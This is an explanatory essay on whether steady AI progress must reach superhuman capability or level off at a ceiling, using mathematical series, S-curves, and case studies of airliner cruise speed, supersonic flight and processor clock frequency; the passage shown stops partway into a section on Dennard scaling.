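# Does continued improvement in AI lead to unlimited capability or to a ceiling?

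## The argument that continued improvement must lead to superhuman AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved for decades, and many people conclude that if they keep improving, at any pace, they must one day surpass humans at everything. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which would then do the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Good with introducing this idea of an "intelligence explosion".

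Continued improvement does not by itself imply that AI will surpass humans, because a quantity can rise forever without passing a given value. Capability here means what a system can do, as opposed to any one score used to measure it. A ceiling is a value that a quantity cannot pass however long it improves. A threshold is a fixed level, here usually the performance of the best humans, and it may lie above or below the ceiling. A plateau is a period in which a quantity stops rising, for whatever reason. Superhuman general capability means doing better than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not have it.

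### Harris's three premises

Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk of June 2016, told his audience that anyone who doubts superhuman AI must find fault with one of three assumptions. Harris is a neuroscientist and writer, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
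3. Humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near one.

Conclusion: unless something interrupts the work, people will build machines more intelligent than themselves.

Harris gives a reason for each premise. Brains are made of atoms and think flexibly across many subjects, so matter can support general intelligence. Improvement will continue because intelligence is so valuable, and Harris can think of nothing short of a civilisation-wrecking disaster that would stop it for good. To support the claim that humans are not near the peak of intelligence, he places a chicken, ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann in ascending order on a line, which he thinks very probably extends much further than anyone now conceives. He adds that speed alone would let a machine outperform its makers. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones,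 so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

Harris argues that the pace of improvement does not matter, and that reaching superhuman AI does not require exponential growth or Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), because "any progress is enough".

That sentence is false on its own. Let *h* be the human threshold and *L* the lowest value that capability never passes as it keeps rising. Capability will pass *h* if and only if *L* is greater than *h*. The premise that people will keep improving their machines implies nothing about *L*. The premise that intelligence is information processing helps a little more, since the human brain proves that some physical system can reach *h*. To argue that capability can exceed *h*, Harris has to rely on his claim about the peak, which he calls the crucial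 insight.

Even that claim is slightly weaker than Harris's argument needs. Harris's peak is the most intelligent system that could exist, while *L* is the level toward which the improvements people actually make are heading, and it can be much lower. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the philosopher David Chalmers included diminishing returns and local maxima among the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A valid version of the argument therefore needs the stronger premise that the improvements people will make, by present methods and any they find later, have either a limit above human level or no limit.

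### Two sums whose steps shrink

Two sums show how much depends on *L*. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., each term is half the one before. After *n* terms the sum is 2 − 1/2^(n−1), which is about 1.998 after ten terms and 1.999998 after twenty, so it keeps rising but never reaches 2. If human performance were 1.9 on this scale, the sum would pass it at the fifth term, but if it were 2.1, the sum would never reach it.

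The steps also shrink in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., but its sum grows past every bound. Nicole Oresme proved this around 1350 by grouping the terms. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is greater than 1/4. The next four terms, from 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so they also add up to more than 1/2. The same is true of the next eight terms, the next sixteen, and so on.

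The sum grows very slowly, though. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and 272,400,600 to pass 20, according to OEIS's *A002387*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of terms, so each further unit multiplies the terms required by about 2.718. Passing 100 takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms, a number that John Wrench calculated exactly in 1968, according to OEIS's *A082912*. A computer adding a billion terms a second would need more than 10^26 years to get there. So even if AI has no ceiling and any continued progress would eventually make it superhuman, the pace still determines whether that takes less than a century or trillions of years.

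No finite run of terms shows whether a sum will grow without limit or approach a ceiling, because that depends on the terms still to come. The harmonic series grows without limit, but if each step after the millionth term is half the one before, the sum approaches a ceiling of about 14.39.

A less contrived example comes from the mathematician A. J. Kempner, who in 1914 removed from the harmonic series every fraction with a 9 in its denominator, such as 1/9, 1/19 and 1/90. The two sums are identical for the first eight terms. By the time the denominators reach 99, the full series has reached 5.18 and the thinned one 4.77, and both are still growing in much the same way. But Kempner proved that the thinned series has a ceiling, which later calculation puts at about 22.92. The sum approaches it so slowly that after 10^24 terms it is still more than 1 short. Kempner could tell the two series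 apart because he knew the rule that produces their terms. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an account of why the systems improve and what that improvement uses up.

### Curves that start out alike

Progress in AI often looks nothing like a sum with shrinking steps, since for long stretches the steps grow. The same difficulty returns in another form. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the current value *A*:

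dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting value and *k* sets the pace. In logistic growth an extra factor slows things down as *A* nears a ceiling *K*:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), which gives A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt))

While *A* is small compared with *K*, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is very nearly exponential. Growth speeds up until *A* reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then slows down. The curve then flattens toward *K*, forming the stretched S shape that gives the S-curve its name. Ord describes the logistic equation as the exponential equation with a correction for an effect such as overcrowding. The correction starts very small and ends up dominating.

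The following figures come from these formulas. All three quantities start at 1 and begin by doubling about once a year.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years the curves differ by about 3 percent, which a modest measurement error would hide. If the human threshold is 100, all three curves pass it during the seventh year, and the ceilings make almost no difference. If the threshold is 5,000, the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 never reaches it, while the other two pass it in the thirteenth year. An observer who predicts at year five that growth will eventually level off may well be right without knowing whether that will happen before or after the threshold.

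Ord finds something similar for AI that improves AI. Outside the simplest family of equations, the returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will run away to infinity.

A flat stretch in the data is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Progress may stall because money runs short or because researchers have exhausted one idea and not yet found another, and it may then resume. In that case, there may be no ceiling, or it may be much higher than the plateau. Growth can also have a ceiling without ever reaching a plateau, as in the halving sum, where every term raises the total but the total never passes a fixed limit.

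### Existence, height and time

Disputes about "the limits of AI" tend to conflate three questions: whether AI capability has a ceiling, whether that ceiling is above human level, and how long AI would take to approach it. Answering one does little to answer the others.

In noughts and crosses, improvement has a ceiling that people already reach. Hutter, a computer scientist, points out that the game has optimal strategies and that nobody can play it more intelligently than by following one. An attentive adult can learn such a strategy, so a machine can at best match human play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end, so players have room to keep improving for a very long time.

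Hutter also discusses a formal measure of intelligence, developed with Shane Legg, that has a ceiling by construction. It assigns every agent a number between 0 and 1, based on the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with more weight on simple ones. A theoretical agent named AIXI gets the maximum score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but real systems could approach its score. This ceiling does not by itself make superhuman AI impossible, because humans may score well below it. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top, though he says he cannot rule it out.

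Whether there is a ceiling can depend on how performance is scored. For chess, Hutter replaces a performance measure *I* that approaches 1 with 1/(1 − *I*), so 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new score has no upper limit, although the players make the same moves as before. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible here, and that the infinity is not a real explosion of intelligence. Any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order also keeps the same machines above the same people. "Better than the best human" therefore depends less on the choice of scale than "unlimited" does, and it is the claim Harris's conclusion requires.

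### Kelly's objection

The best-known challenge on this point came from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) names Harris among those who take a takeover by superhuman AI seriously, and argues that their belief rests on the idea that intelligence has an infinite scale. He finds no evidence for such a scale. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, he writes, so reason is probably finite too. He also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and suggests that the limit might be human intelligence itself, or only a short distance above it.

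The two objections need different answers. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, replies that even if Kelly is right that intelligence is finite, superintelligence need not be unlimited, since "it only needs to outperform us". Kelly's own example of speed illustrates the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about thirty million times faster than a good sprinter, so that limit never stopped anyone from building a car. Likewise, a limit on intelligence far above human level would not undermine Harris's conclusion.

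The suggestion that humans are at the maximum is more serious, because it denies Harris's third premise. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, accepts that intelligence cannot be infinite and describes what limits human intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which random misfiring would spoil their signals, and evolution selected for reproduction within small groups, not for scientific or technical skill. A computer shares few of these constraints. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence at the highest level possible for any intelligence. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has measured how far humans are from the maximum, but Kelly offers no evidence that humans have reached it.

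Kelly's better argument is that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, with trade-offs between them, rather than a single quantity. He concludes that machines will beat humans at some kinds, but no single machine will beat them at everything. The Princeton CITP post answers with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them. A reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of center field, while nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. The objection has some force. The baseball example shows that all-round superiority is a coherent idea, but whether AI can achieve it depends on how high the ceiling is for each kind of task.

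### Where a ceiling comes from

Some ceilings come from physics, which limits how fast signals travel and how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. No invention can overcome these limits, but they may be so far above human-level intelligence that they hardly affect Harris's argument.

Other limits come from the task itself. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can do better than perfect play. Prediction is also limited, because some outcomes are partly random or depend on details too fine to observe. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Where people already perform near the limit of a task, a machine can do only slightly better.

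The measuring scale can also impose a ceiling. A test marked out of 100 cannot register improvement beyond 100, and a perfect mark does not measure performance on harder questions that the test left out. A different scale can make the same progress look unlimited. In Ord's example, as a system's reliability rises to 100 percent, the average time between its failures rises to infinity, so a plot of the percentage levels off while a plot of the time between failures for the same system shoots upward.

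The remaining source of a ceiling, the method or cost of a particular technology, most weakens Harris's inference from his premises to his conclusion. Ord observes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) may fall far short of the best that could be done with the same computing power. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require. Engineers can sometimes get past such a ceiling by changing the method. But improvement may also stop well below the physical limit because no customer will pay for something better, even if engineers know how to build it.

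## Airliner cruise speed since the Boeing 707

Airliners became almost six times faster in the thirty years up to 1958. They have not become faster since, apart from two supersonic types that have both left service. Speeds stopped rising far below any physical limit because flying faster cost too much.

| Airliner | In service from | Cruise speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford Trimotor | late 1920s | 170 |
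| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 330 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1949 | 500 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 970 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 900 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,170 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 |

These figures are rounded. The figure for the 707 is its fast cruise speed, and crews who wanted to save fuel flew it more slowly, so the decline since then is smaller than it looks.

From 1928 to 1958, cruise speed doubled about every twelve years. At that pace, an airliner in 2026 would cruise at about 50,000 km/h, which is more than Earth's escape velocity. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski has used the plateau in airliner speed as a warning about computing. But aircraft were already far faster than any human when they reached that plateau. The best sprinters reach about 45 km/h, and a 787 flies twenty times as fast.

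### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

In a May 1961 essay in the magazine *Analog*, excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He took the prediction from a graph of the fastest vehicle of each period, which members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research had drawn in 1953.

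The graph begins with a person running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC. A horse reaches 30 mph in about 2000 BC, ships reach 40 mph by 1800, and a train reaches 128 mph in 1905. Aircraft start at 30 mph in 1903 and reach 200 mph in the 1920s, 500 mph in the late 1930s, the speed of sound in 1947 and twice that in 1952, after which the graph switches to rockets. Some of the points are doubtful. For example, the fastest clipper ships of the 1850s reached only about 25 mph. More accurate points would not change the shape of the graph much.

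On ordinary graph paper the line lies almost flat for thousands of years and then shoots up. Stine replotted it with a logarithmic scale for speed, on which exponential growth makes a straight line, and it still bent upward. It bent upward even when he added a reversed logarithmic scale for time. Speed had therefore grown faster than exponentially, and growth of that kind can reach infinity on a definite date. Stine gave no formula, but the simplest curve that behaves this way is

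v(t) = C/(T − t)

where *v* is speed, *t* is the date, *C* is a constant and *T* is the date on which the formula divides by zero. Speed doubles each time the remaining time halves. If *T* is 1982, speed doubles in the ten and a half years after 1961, again in the next five and a quarter, and so on. Those intervals shrink like the terms of the halving sum, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 1982.

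The graph had a good record when Stine wrote. In 1953 Air Force officers had used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik reached orbit that October. Stine expected a person in orbit in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin flew that April. But top speeds later stopped following the curve. Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h on its way back from the Moon in May 1969, and no crewed vehicle has gone much faster since. The fastest crewed vehicle in use in 1982 was the Space Shuttle, at about 28,000 km/h.

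Stine had already described the reason in the same essay. Each new kind of vehicle got faster quickly and then levelled off at its practical limit. The overall speed curve was a chain of these S-curves, and it kept steepening only because people kept inventing new kinds of vehicle. Its past rise did not guarantee that they would invent another. To extend the curve to 1982, Stine had to assume that a new propulsion system would arrive within a few years, and he admitted he had no idea what it would be.

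In *STINE*, a 1997 mailing-list post, the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick dismisses the graphs as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That is a little harsh, since the 1957 prediction did come true. But governments were already developing long-range rockets in 1953, so the graph was most reliable for machines that were already funded.

Stine applied the same method to other trends. His curves implied that everyone born after 2000 would have an unlimited lifespan, barring accidents, and that each individual would have the energy output of the Sun by 1981. In *PREDICTION*, another post to the same list, Sullivan (1996) recommends the essay as an early source of ideas about a technological "singularity" and as an example of how badly simple extrapolation can fail.

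*Plateau of Progress*, a post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, reproduces a graph of top speed by George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic. On a logarithmic scale, top speed climbs steadily for two centuries and then stays flat for several decades. Whitesides noted that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, but Kelly bet against it.

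### Why drag climbs near the speed of sound

For airliners, the practical limit that Stine mentioned comes mostly from the way air behaves near the speed of sound. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. Drag begins to climb well before Mach 1:

1. Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft itself is still flying slower. The flight speed at which this first happens is the critical Mach number, perhaps 0.75 for an airliner.
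2. Above that speed, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing. It ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps.
3. The shock turns energy of motion into heat, and the engines have to supply that energy. Engineers call the resulting force wave drag. A strong shock can also make the air behind it break away from the wing, which adds more drag and shakes the aircraft.
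4. A little faster still, at the drag-divergence Mach number, total drag starts to rise steeply. For modern airliners this happens near Mach 0.85.

Under a rule of thumb called Lock's law, the wave-drag coefficient is about 20(M − M_c)⁴, where *M* is the Mach number and *M_c* the critical Mach number. (A drag coefficient measures drag after allowing for speed, air density and wing size.) Suppose *M_c* is 0.75 and all other drag has a coefficient of 0.025, which is realistic for a large jet. Wave drag then adds 0.5 percent to the other drag at Mach 0.80, 8 percent at 0.85, 40 percent at 0.90 and 128 percent at 0.95. The formula is crude and holds only for speeds just above the critical one, but it correctly shows that drag rises very little at first and then steeply.

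Sweeping the wings back delays the rise in drag to a higher speed, as the 707's designers knew. The flatter-topped wing sections that came into use from the 1970s also delay it, but manufacturers mostly used that gain to build thicker, lighter wings that save fuel at the same speed.

### What doubling the speed costs in fuel

The Breguet range equation turns drag into fuel. For a jet in steady cruise it is

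R = (V/c)(L/D) ln(W₀/W₁)

where *R* is the distance flown, *V* the speed, *c* the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, *L/D* the ratio of lift to drag, *W₀* the weight at the start of the cruise, *W₁* the weight at the end, and ln the natural logarithm.

The derivation starts from level flight, where lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. An aircraft of weight *W* therefore needs a thrust of *W*/(*L/D*) and burns fuel at the rate *cW*/(*L/D*) while covering *V* kilometres an hour. Dividing speed by fuel burn gives the distance per unit of fuel, (*V/c*)(*L/D*)/*W*. Adding this up as the weight falls from *W₀* to *W₁* gives the logarithm.

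National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) gives Concorde's speed as Mach 2, or about 1,350 mph. The Boeing 747-400 flew the same Atlantic routes from 1989.

| | Boeing 747-400 | Concorde |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *V* (km/h) | 900 | 2,170 |
| *c* (per hour) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *L/D* | 17 | 7.1 |
| (V/c)(L/D) (km) | 25,500 | 12,800 |

London to New York is about 5,550 km. For the 747, W₀/W₁ = e^(5,550/25,500) = 1.24, so it burns 0.24 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. For Concorde the ratio is e^(5,550/12,800) = 1.54, so it burns 0.54 tonnes, 2.2 times as much as the 747.

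The gap was wider per passenger. Concorde weighed about 79 tonnes empty and had about 100 seats, while a 747-400 weighed about 180 tonnes and had about 400. Concorde's empty weight per seat was therefore roughly 1.75 times as high, and multiplying this by the earlier ratio gives nearly four times the fuel per seat. The equation also leaves out take-off and climb, when Concorde burned extra fuel in its afterburners.

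Concorde was less fuel-efficient than the 747 because shock waves at Mach 2 and the slender wing that supersonic flight requires reduced its *L/D*, the lift per unit of drag, to less than half the 747's. Its *V/c*, the distance flown per unit of fuel for a given thrust, was about 20 percent better, though. Its engines burned twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, but the plane covered 2.4 times the distance in that hour.

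The faster an airliner already flies, the less time a further increase in speed saves. Ignoring stops, wind and climb, the London to New York flight takes 33 hours at the Trimotor's speed, 17 at the DC-3's, 11 at the Stratocruiser's and about 6 at the 787's. Each doubling of speed halves the flight time, so successive doublings save 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the original time. Even instant travel would save a 787 passenger only about six hours.

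The two effects together give a best speed. Let *a* be what an hour of flight costs the passengers, crew and owner, and *F(V)* the cost of fuel and everything else that rises with speed. The trip costs aR/V + F(V), and that total is lowest where

aR/V² = F′(V)

The left side is the value of the time saved by flying 1 km/h faster, and the right side is the extra cost. The extra cost is small below Mach 0.8, but beyond about Mach 0.85 it rises so fast that even a large change in *a* barely changes the best speed. This helps explain why cruise speeds hardly changed over six decades, even though incomes and oil prices changed a great deal. Based on the figures from Lock's law, flying at Mach 0.90 instead of 0.85 would save about twenty minutes on the flight to New York and burn roughly a quarter more fuel.

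Well above Mach 1 the drag coefficient falls again, so a second optimum cruise speed can exist near Mach 2. Concorde's designers aimed for this speed. Nobody could have reached it by making the 707 a little faster each year, because every aircraft in between would have been worse than the 707.

### Booms, fuel prices and fares

Noise was another drawback of supersonic flight, besides fuel use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that an aircraft flying above Mach 1 creates shock waves along its whole length. As they spread, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder. The noise reaches everyone along the route, most of whom gain nothing from the flight.

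In 1964 the FAA had military aircraft make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test how much the public would accept. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the test was a major catalyst for the failure of the US supersonic programme. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's planned supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971. Two years later the FAA banned civil flights above Mach 1 over the United States. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, which raised operating costs most for the aircraft that burned the most fuel.

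Concorde entered service in 1976 with only two airlines, British Airways and Air France, and 14 aircraft. Its Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers for just seven months. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London on Concorde cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest scheduled fare. Too few people paid for tickets to justify building more aircraft. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes Concorde's retirement in 2003 to safety concerns, high operating costs and weak demand.

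A later case shows the effect of demand more clearly, because it involved neither sonic booms nor a ban. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly at about Mach 0.95 to 0.98. Airlines preferred lower running costs, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped it in favour of what became the 787, which was expected to use about 20 percent less fuel at ordinary speed.

Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the 707's speed for 27 years, and the SR-71, a US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that first flew in 1964, set a record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976. Aircraft could therefore fly much faster if someone would pay for it. Physics still mattered, because wave drag makes faster flight more expensive. But the airliner plateau is economic. Cruise speed stopped rising far below the physical ceiling because the next increase would cost more than buyers thought it was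 worth.

Boeing and many airlines expected airliners to keep getting faster, even though engineers had the Breguet equation by the 1920s and understood the drag rise by the 1940s. By 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the planned supersonic 2707s. Boeing designed the 747 to convert easily to a freighter because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over the passenger trade. The best-informed people in the industry understood drag but misjudged what passengers would pay and what people on the ground would tolerate.

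### What improved instead

Airliners kept improving after 1958. New airliners delivered in 2014 burned about 45 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those delivered in 1968. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with about one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, so flying became nearly forty times safer. US domestic fares have fallen by roughly 40 to 50 percent after inflation since the government stopped setting them in 1978.

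Longer range also reduced travel times. The first 707s often had to refuel when they crossed the Atlantic westward against the wind, while airlines now fly the 15,300 km from Singapore to New York without stopping. Cutting out a two-hour stop saves as much time as a sizeable increase in speed and doesn't require flying near Mach 1.

A graph of cruise speed would show none of this, and anyone who used it to measure progress in aviation would conclude that progress ended in 1958. A forecaster in 1958 could have correctly predicted that aircraft would keep improving for another sixty years, but would have been wrong to infer that they would get faster.

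### Supersonic flight in 2026

The plateau may not be permanent. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise limit. Operators could fly above Mach 1 over the United States if they showed that the boom raised pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is roughly a twentieth of Concorde's boom, which was about 2 pounds per square foot. The FAA points out that the 1973 rule was meant to protect people from booms, not to prohibit speed itself.

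The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 2 July, with comments due by 17 August (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026). The FAA also planned a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, for later in 2026. The agency aimed to finalize both rules by mid-2027 (Walsh, *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*, 2026).

An airliner can meet such a limit by flying high and only modestly above Mach 1. Sound travels faster in the warmer air at lower altitudes, which bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. This works up to about Mach 1.3 in good conditions. An airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles at that speed would save about an hour and a half over a 787, much less than Concorde saved over the Atlantic.

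NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter. Its X-59, a research aircraft shaped to soften the shock waves, first flew in October 2025. It passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026, according to Wall's *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time* (2026). A week later it reached its intended test conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, and acoustic tests were the next phase, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA eventually wants to fly it over towns to learn how residents react.

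Boom Supersonic, of Colorado, is the company furthest along with a supersonic airliner. Its planned Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, according to the company's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025), which lists 130 orders and pre-orders. Overture would still be slower than Concorde, and its order book is about as large as the one for Boeing's 2707 was.

Boom fired the core of its engine for the first time on 21 November 2026. Ryan (2026) notes in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* that the company still has to test complete engines and get the version for its airliner, Overture, certified. Boom had set a 2029 target for Overture, but Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, a Boom customer, said in October, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

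The travel blog View from the Wing argues that the new rule leaves the hardest problems unsolved, including engines, airport noise and finding enough routes with passengers who will pay for speed. This seems right, because the rule removes one cause of the plateau but doesn't reduce drag or fuel costs.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Airliners are a problem for Harris's second premise, that people will continue to improve their intelligent machines. People continued to improve airliners, but speed stopped rising because they worked on fuel efficiency, safety and price instead. AI developers could likewise keep improving their systems for decades by making them cheaper and more reliable, while capability stays roughly constant.

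AI capability would level off as airliner speed did only if each further improvement cost much more than the last and buyers valued it less. The second condition is plausible for routine work. Once a system keeps a company's accounts without errors, a more capable one is worth little more. The condition is much less plausible for open-ended work such as drug discovery, where a better researcher may find things that a worse one never would. Faster travel can save at most the time the trip takes, but nobody has identified a similar limit on the value of better thinking.

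The costs also differ, because an airliner has to overcome air resistance on every fast flight, and each passenger pays a share of that cost. Developers can train an AI system once and spread the cost over all its users, although each use also costs something. Kelly makes a related point on his blog, that information technologies have generally improved much faster than energy-based ones such as transport. These differences are a reason to expect an economic plateau in AI to come later or at a higher level, but they don't rule one out.

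Buyers are paying for AI at present. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic (2025) announced a backlog of more than $1.25 billion for a gas turbine that will generate electricity for AI data centres. The turbine uses the same core as the Overture's engine, and deliveries should begin in mid-2027, well before any Boom airliner flies. Boom is counting on these sales to help fund its work on faster airliners. The backlog shows strong demand for computing power today, but not whether buyers will pay for a system that costs ten times as much and is only slightly more capable.

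Airline passengers would not pay to fly at Mach 3, but one air force paid for a Mach 3 aircraft, the SR-71. Similarly, even if the AI that most people buy reached a plateau, a government or a single rich company might have its own reasons to go further, and Harris's conclusion requires only that somebody builds a superhuman system. How much protection an economic plateau gives therefore depends on the cost of going further. A state could afford a few dozen reconnaissance aircraft without a commercial market for them. If the last steps to superhuman AI cost more than any one government or company will spend, developers will need ordinary customers, as Concorde did.

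## Processor clock frequency and the growth of total computing power

Between 1971 and 2004, the clock frequency of Intel's processors rose about 5,000-fold, but over the next twenty years it rose by less than two-thirds. Computers still kept getting more powerful because engineers found other ways to perform more calculations per second.

A processor's clock is an electrical signal that swings between high and low at a steady rate, and one full swing is a clock cycle. During a cycle, signals pass through a chain of transistors (microscopic electrical switches), and the processor stores the result before the next cycle begins. Adding two whole numbers takes about one cycle. A 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) processor goes through 3.8 billion cycles a second. Raising the frequency speeds up almost any program without requiring a rewrite.

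| Year | Intel processor | Clock frequency (MHz) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 |
| 1979 | 8088 | 5 |
| 1989 | 486 | 25 |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 |

Intel (2024) announced the Core i9-14900KS as the world's fastest desktop processor, and its 6.2 GHz is still the highest factory-set frequency on sale. The chip only reaches that speed in short bursts, and its base frequency is 3.2 GHz, according to TechSpot's *Intel Core i9-14900KS*, which is lower than the Pentium 4's. Intel's next desktop chips will reach 5.5 GHz, according to a leak described in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (Haslam, 2026). Intel will probably present them in January 2027, according to *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* (Roach, 2026).

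Clock frequency doubled roughly every two years in the 1990s. If it had kept doing so after 2004, a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,800 GHz. As with airliners, it levelled off far above the nearest biological equivalent. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, though a single clock cycle accomplishes very little.

### Intel's forecasts and the chips it cancelled

Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, reviewed the history of processor clock frequency in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001). Frequency levelled off in the mid-1980s but had not reached a ceiling, and growth resumed in the 1990s after manufacturers moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power except when it switches. Intel also underestimated how far frequency would rise. In 1989 it extended twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over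 250 MHz, about a sixth of the frequency the Pentium 4 reached that year.

Gelsinger then predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year ran at about 3.6 GHz, so this forecast was six to eight times too high, but his forecast of a billion transistors on a chip came true.

Yet Gelsinger knew about the problem. The same paper calculates that power consumption would become "prohibitively large for any practical application" if existing trends continued. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that, without a change of design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the Sun's surface five years later. He seems to have expected engineers to solve the heat problem and maintain the frequency trend. So does his colleague Paul Otellini, who told developers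 in August 2001 that the Pentium 4's design would "scale to 10 gigahertz over its lifetime" (Otellini, *Keynote Transcript*, 2001).

Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz. In 2004 Intel scrapped Tejas, the chip's planned successor, apparently because high-frequency chips were hard to produce and used a lot of power, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. That October Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* notes that this ended a 25-year run in which Intel's clock frequencies rose more than 750-fold.

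Intel could probably have built the 4 GHz Pentium 4 it cancelled in 2004. "It was not that we couldn't get there," Intel's Jeff Austin said in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. But the extra performance no longer justified the extra power. The Register expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006 (*Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, 2004), but Intel did not sell a desktop chip with a base frequency of 4 GHz until 2014.

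### Dennard scaling and why it ended

For thirty years, engineers could raise the frequency without making chips much hotter per unit of area, because transistors were shrinking. A transistor that switches in every cycle uses power of roughly

P = CV²f

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* the supply voltage and *f* the frequency. Each switch takes energy of about CV², and *f* is the number of switches per second.

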